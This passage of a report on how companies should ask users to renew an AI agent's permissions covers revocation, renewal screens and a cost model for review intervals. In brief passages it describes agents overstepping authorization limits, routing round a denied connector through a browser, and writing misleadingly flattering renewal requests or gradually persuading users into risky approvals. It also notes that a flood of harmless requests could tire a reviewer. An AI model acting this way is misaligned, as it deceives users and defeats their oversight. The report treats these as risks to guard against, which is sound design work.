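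The best question probably combines the summary with the choices from the blank list, none of them preselected. The user would see what the agent did and the most it could do, then pick a level of authority. Wei and Xiong recommend that an approval screen show the consequence and a less intrusive alternative. "Accept but never decline" is such an alternative, and a yes-or-no question would leave it out.

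Some users will want a limit that the screen doesn't offer. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe it in ordinary language, have a language model turn it into strict rules, and then review and correct them. In their example, a user allows access to a project's folders but not to its financial ones, and the model blocks a folder called "financials2023". The user needs to review the rules because they can miss part of what she meant. If they list folders by name, they may not cover next year's accounts, so she should also see how they treat new folders.

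### 6. Confirm that a refusal takes effect

The further an action has progressed, the less a refusal can stop. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access can prevent future reads, but information the agent has already stored needs separate controls. Cancelling a request the agent has already submitted requires help from the service that received it. Nobody can take back information that has reached another person.

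Suppose that at 9:00 the user withdraws the agent's permission to send email, and a reply is scheduled for 9:05. If the agent checked its permission only when it wrote the reply, it may still send it. Shajari's system avoids this problem by numbering each version of the agent's authority. An order approved under version 41 fails if the current version is 42 when the order is about to take effect. The email program could reject the scheduled reply in the same way.

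Refusing an agent one route may also leave others open. Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. An agent that loses its calendar connector might open the same calendar in a browser where the user is signed in. The company should therefore block the result, such as any change to the user's calendar, on every route it controls.

Saved logins are the hardest form of access to revoke. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often impersonate their users when they browse, and that the outside service can't tell the difference. A supermarket, for example, can't block the agent without also blocking the customer. The paper recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent. Until shops accept these, the company that runs the agent should delete the saved login and tell the user how to sign out other devices or change their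 password.

The company can then test the refusal by having the agent attempt the forbidden task under safe conditions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents on each task four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped its limits at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A few repeated tests should therefore catch many persistent faults, but they could miss a rare one.

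When a user refuses to renew a permission, the company should send her a short confirmation that also lists any actions it was too late to stop: "Your agent can no longer answer invitations. We cancelled two waiting replies. One had already gone to Priya." Any later activity under that permission, such as a summary of an inbox she has disconnected, is a sign that the refusal failed. She needs a way to report it and have the company delete the data it kept.

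### When renewal goes wrong

Bulk approval is the easiest failure to detect. If most users keep every permission, including ones the agent hasn't used for months, in less time than it takes to read the screen, they probably aren't considering each one. A fast answer can still be careful, since someone with three familiar permissions may need only a few seconds. The company can remove the "Keep all" button for permissions that affect other people or money, and ask about those on a separate day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring more effort from users, such as giving a reason, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, but warn that too many such demands would lead to the automatic approval they were meant to prevent.

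A lapse can also break tasks the user depends on. If permission to read email ends while she is travelling, the agent may miss a message about a changed flight. Signs of this problem include failed tasks and users restoring a permission within hours of losing it. The renewal prompt should state what will stop working if the permission lapses, for instance that the morning summary will leave out email. A short grace period would let the agent finish work in progress or hand it back. Restoring permission to read email shouldn't also restore the agent's old schedules or its permission to send.

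The company takes a risk if it lets the agent write its own renewal request, even though the agent has the details and writes well. If its training rewarded approvals, the agent could learn to mention the lunches it arranged and leave out the client it turned down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper raises the related problem of how to detect an agent that gradually persuades inattentive users to approve risky actions. Warning signs include requests that become vaguer over time, arrive when the user is busy, or get approved more often after the agent rewords them.

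The company should write the question itself and take the figures from the activity log. The agent could add a comment, clearly marked as its own. Wei and Xiong's model provides a further safeguard. Permissions arrive through a separate signed channel, so nothing in the agent's ordinary text can widen them, not even a statement such as "she has agreed to this."

### Objections to asking again

The most obvious objection is that reviews give people another task, when they use an agent to have fewer. The design reduces this burden by ending idle permissions with a notice and asking questions only about powers that matter. In the calendar user's case, that leaves perhaps five or six questions, some of which she can answer together. Someone with sixty permissions would still have a real burden, though, and Yan's result suggests that users can end up spending the time they save on prompts on rules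 instead. A company should therefore measure the total time its users spend on permissions, including reviews.

Re-authorization could also do the most harm to the people who rely on the agent most. A blind user may depend on it to read her mail, and someone with a serious illness may be unable to answer questions for weeks. If the agent lost its permissions whenever a user didn't respond, these people would lose help when they most needed it. Tomašev and colleagues raise the related concern that costly safety checks could become a luxury and leave poorer users with less reliable agents, and they argue for a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

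Voice-based questions and longer grace periods would help. A user could also decide in advance that certain essential permissions continue without an answer, or name a trusted person to renew them. Both are explicit decisions that let her protect the services she can't do without, but they weaken the protection re-authorization gives someone who may find it hard to notice a mistake. A trusted person could also abuse the role, so the user should be able to limit or revoke it.

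The hardest objection to answer is that the review could give false reassurance. If the user pressed "Keep all" without reading, permissions she never decided to grant would look deliberately approved, as they do after a manager's bulk approval, and the company could cite the review in a dispute.

This objection counts heavily against the ticked list. It counts less against a question that tells the user something she didn't know and makes her choose a level, because some people will discover a power they want to remove. But no screen can guarantee that she thinks about her choice. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing people the limits of a policy clearly and recording the version they approved. A company could also record which other permissions were on the screen and how long she spent there. The record might show that on 1 April she kept the agent's power to answer invitations, along with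 eleven other permissions, in nine seconds.

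## Choosing how often to ask again

Someone has to choose the interval between scheduled reviews. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often tires people and pushes them to grant broad permissions, while asking too rarely leaves stale authority in place. The simple model below illustrates what the right interval depends on. The model is this report's own, and its dollar figures are invented.

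### The yearly cost of an interval

Suppose a user reviews one standing permission every T years. Each review imposes a burden c on her, mostly in time. Permissions become unwanted at a rate of r per year, and an unwanted one does harm worth h per year until she ends it. At each review, she catches an unwanted permission with probability q.

She carries out 1/T reviews a year, so reviewing costs her c/T. The harm takes slightly longer to work out. A permission can become unwanted at any time between two reviews, so on average half an interval passes before the next one. Each time she misses it, it lasts another full interval. She needs 1/q reviews on average to catch it, which means 1/q − 1 misses. The permission therefore outlasts her wish for it by T/2 + T·(1/q − 1) years, which simplifies to T·(1/q − 1/2). Multiplying this by r and h gives the yearly harm, so:

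*yearly cost = c/T + r·h·T·(1/q − 1/2)*

As the interval grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal:

*best interval = √(c / (r·h·(1/q − 1/2)))*

This approximation treats every permission as one that could still become unwanted, including those that already have, so it works only when unwanted permissions are a small share of the total.

Suppose each review takes a minute and a half of her time, which costs $0.50 at $20 an hour. Suppose also that one permission in five becomes unwanted each year, and that each unwanted permission causes $50 of harm a year.

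| Share of unwanted permissions she catches at each review | Best interval | Yearly cost | Share of permissions that are unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 115 days | $3.16 | 3% |
| 60% | 76 days | $4.83 | 5% |
| 13.6% | 31 days | $11.71 | 10% |
| 5% | 18 days | $19.75 | 16% |

The two lowest rates are the overall rate for Anthropic's testers and their rate after fifty or more prompts. The 60% is roughly the share of unrequested actions that people refused when Yan asked them about every action. Nobody has measured the rate for a periodic review of an agent's permissions, so these are only reference points. The approximation overstates the cost by about 6% and 9% in the last two rows because unwanted permissions are common there.

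The exact interval matters less than the table suggests. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the yearly cost by only 25%, so with perfect attention a review every 230 days would cost $3.95 instead of $3.16. The harm a permission can do matters more. If she catches 60% of unwanted permissions, a permission that could do $2 of harm a year needs a review about once a year, and one that could do $200 needs a review every 38 days. A single interval for all permissions, such as the 90-day or one-year limit in financial rules, will be too short for some and too long for others.

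### The same problem in factories and networks

Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because some machines can fail unnoticed until someone inspects them. Hiroshima University's *When should a product under warranty be inspected?* describes a production line that slowly drifts out of adjustment. Stopping the line to inspect it costs money, but so do the defective goods it makes between inspections, so the total cost is high when inspections are very frequent or very rare and lowest somewhere in between.

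*How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) solves a version in which inspections never miss a fault. In its example, a machine earns $1,000 a day and has a 1% chance of failing on any day. An inspection costs $100 and a repair $5,000. The best interval is 4.66 days, which earns $906 a day. The square-root formula gives about 4.5 days, although it ignores the repair cost. Inspecting every ten days would still earn $894 a day, so earnings are also fairly flat near the best interval here.

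Digital certificates, which prove a website's or device's identity, can expire sooner when renewing them takes almost no effort. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, describes a similar balance, in which a credential should expire soon enough to limit misuse but not so soon that reissuing it becomes a burden. Automation has removed most of that burden. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) reports that browser makers were limiting website certificates to 398 days, that the certificate provider Let's Encrypt already issued certificates lasting three months, and that researchers had proposed about four days. In *Atlas* (2026), a system for internet-connected devices, software renews each certificate 30 days before it expires.

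The best interval is proportional to the square root of the work each renewal takes, so going from 398 days to four would make sense if renewal took about one ten-thousandth as much work. A reduction that large is plausible when a program takes over renewals from an administrator. A company can't reduce the work of a person's decision nearly that much, so the lifetime of an agent's credentials is a poor guide to how often its user should review them.

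### When more questions mean less attention

The formula gives shorter review intervals for people who pay less attention. This is correct if the catch rate stays the same, but more frequent reviews may lower it. Reviewing the calendar user's twelve permissions every 31 days instead of every 115 would raise the number of questions from about 38 a year to about 140.

Suppose a company starts by assuming that its users catch every unwanted permission when asked again, then measures how many they do catch and shortens the interval between requests to match. The first two of the falling catch rates in this table are the testers' figures, and the rest are invented.

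| Interval | Catch rate the company expected | Actual catch rate | Share of permissions that are unwanted | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 days | 100% | 13.6% | 30% | $16.70 |
| 31 days | 13.6% | 5% | 25% | $18.35 |
| 18 days | 5% | 2% | 33% | $26.57 |

The approximation no longer works here because so many permissions are unwanted, so the table uses a different formula. A permission stays wanted for five years on average. If it then stays in force for another D years, the unwanted share is D/(5 + D).

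The company follows the formula correctly each time, yet the user ends up with more than six times as many questions to answer and more unwanted permissions in place than when she started. She might also stop the questions by allowing everything, as some users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* did.

Asking more often reduces harm only if the catch rate at each review falls by a smaller proportion than the interval between reviews. If halving the interval also halves the catch rate, the user catches no more unwanted permissions each year but spends twice as long on reviews.

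Studies of health workers suggest that either outcome is possible. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) tested whether health workers in the Seattle area remembered messages from a public health study. Each additional message a week from the local health department cut the odds of remembering the study's message by 41.2%. If people would otherwise remember 60% of messages, one more a week would lower that to about 47%. A sender who went from one message a week to two would therefore still have more messages remembered in total.

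Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found a steeper decline among 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. A typical clinician received about three per visit. If the extra reminders caused the decline, adding a fourth would reduce the total number accepted by about 7%. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had good reasons to reject them.

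It is less clear whether attention also fades when the questions are months apart. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people didn't rise over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

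Attention to warnings may also recover after a break. In the three-week app-store experiment described earlier, students were more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without warnings. A review every few months may therefore tire people much less than the approval prompts behind the 5% figure.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests and then becomes less reliable with each additional one. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, sending all 125 actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue and hasn't been tested on people. The simulation also suggests that an attacker could get a harmful request approved by sending many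 harmless ones first.

Other companies' questions also take up the user's attention. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* argues that every unnecessary question leaves people with less attention for the questions that need it. An agent company that counts only the minute and a half its own review takes will therefore ask too often.

Improving the question is a better response to poor attention than asking more often. If a clearer review takes three minutes instead of a minute and a half but raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%, the best interval becomes 107 days and the yearly cost falls from $11.71 to $6.83. The clearer review would remain cheaper until it took nearly six times as long as the original.

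When users spend less time on each review but approve at the same rate, they may be paying less attention, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The company can check by later asking a sample of users whether they still want what they approved. If many don't, it should change the question before asking more often.

### Adding lapse on silence

If permissions lapse when the user doesn't respond to a review, some that the user still wants can end by mistake. Let m be the share of wanted permissions that lapse this way at each review, and L the burden of losing one. The burden of each review then rises from c to c + m·L.

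Suppose a fifth of wanted permissions lapse by mistake, and each lapse costs $3 in missed tasks and time spent restoring the permission. Suppose also that each review ends 80% of unwanted permissions, since many people won't answer. A review now costs $1.10 in total, the best interval is about 140 days, and the yearly cost is $5.74.

This is about half of what the user would pay if her permissions continued by default and she caught only 13.6% of the unwanted ones, but more than the $4.83 she would pay if she caught 60%. With these figures, letting permissions lapse when she doesn't respond is worthwhile only if she would otherwise catch fewer than about 47% of the unwanted ones.

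The cost of a mistaken lapse can change the answer. If losing a permission cost $50, as it might for the sole trader with a tax return due, the best interval between requests would be about 14 months and the yearly cost would be $17.75. She would be better off letting that permission continue, even with the testers' 13.6% catch rate.

*Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system* (Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante) found the same two effects in a more detailed model of safety equipment. In that model, inspections can miss a fault or report one that isn't there, much as a review can miss an unwanted permission or end a wanted one. In an example based on a soft-drink factory, raising the share of missed faults from zero to 60% shortened the best interval from 687 to 449 units of time. Raising the rate of false alarms from 20% to 60% lengthened it from 606 to 847.

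They also conclude that if maintenance is bad enough, "it may be more prudent to do nothing". The permission model gives the same result for short periods. If nobody ever reviewed a new permission, the expected harm in its first year would be just under $5, but reviewing it every 31 days would cost $5.85 in time alone. So a person who catches 13.6% of unwanted permissions and tries an agent for a year would be better off without those reviews. After five years without review, however, the permission would have a 63% chance of being unwanted, and the expected harm would be about $32 a year.

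### What the model leaves out

The model treats harm as a steady yearly amount. A permission with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss has the same average harm as one that wastes $50 every year, so the model gives both the same review interval. Most people would want to review the first sooner because they couldn't afford the loss. But even a monthly review offers little protection if the loss can happen the next day, so a spending limit or a separate approval for each large payment would help more.

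It also assesses each permission separately, although permissions to read and send email are more dangerous together. Tomašev and colleagues recommend checking the combined effect of large numbers of individual permissions. Counting the extra harm would shorten the interval between reviews for both email permissions. Reviewing them on one screen would also show the user the combination, and would probably take less time than two separate reviews.

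The user might ignore harm to other people. If the agent's mistakes harm her clients as much as they harm her, the total harm is twice what she counts, and the best interval with perfect attention falls from 115 days to 82. The company might prefer an interval longer than 115 days, because it loses business when permissions end and bears little of the harm when they continue.

The assumption that permissions become unwanted at a steady rate is also doubtful. One question about the Lisbon fare search in the week the trip ended would have been more useful than several on fixed dates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a credential can still be valid after its task has finished. Asking again whenever a trip or task ends would let the company schedule reviews less often.

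Finally, in the model, every review is an independent chance for the user to catch an unwanted permission. In practice, someone who misses one in March because the label confuses her will probably miss it again in June. For her, and for anyone who presses "Keep all" every time, more frequent reviews add work and catch almost nothing.
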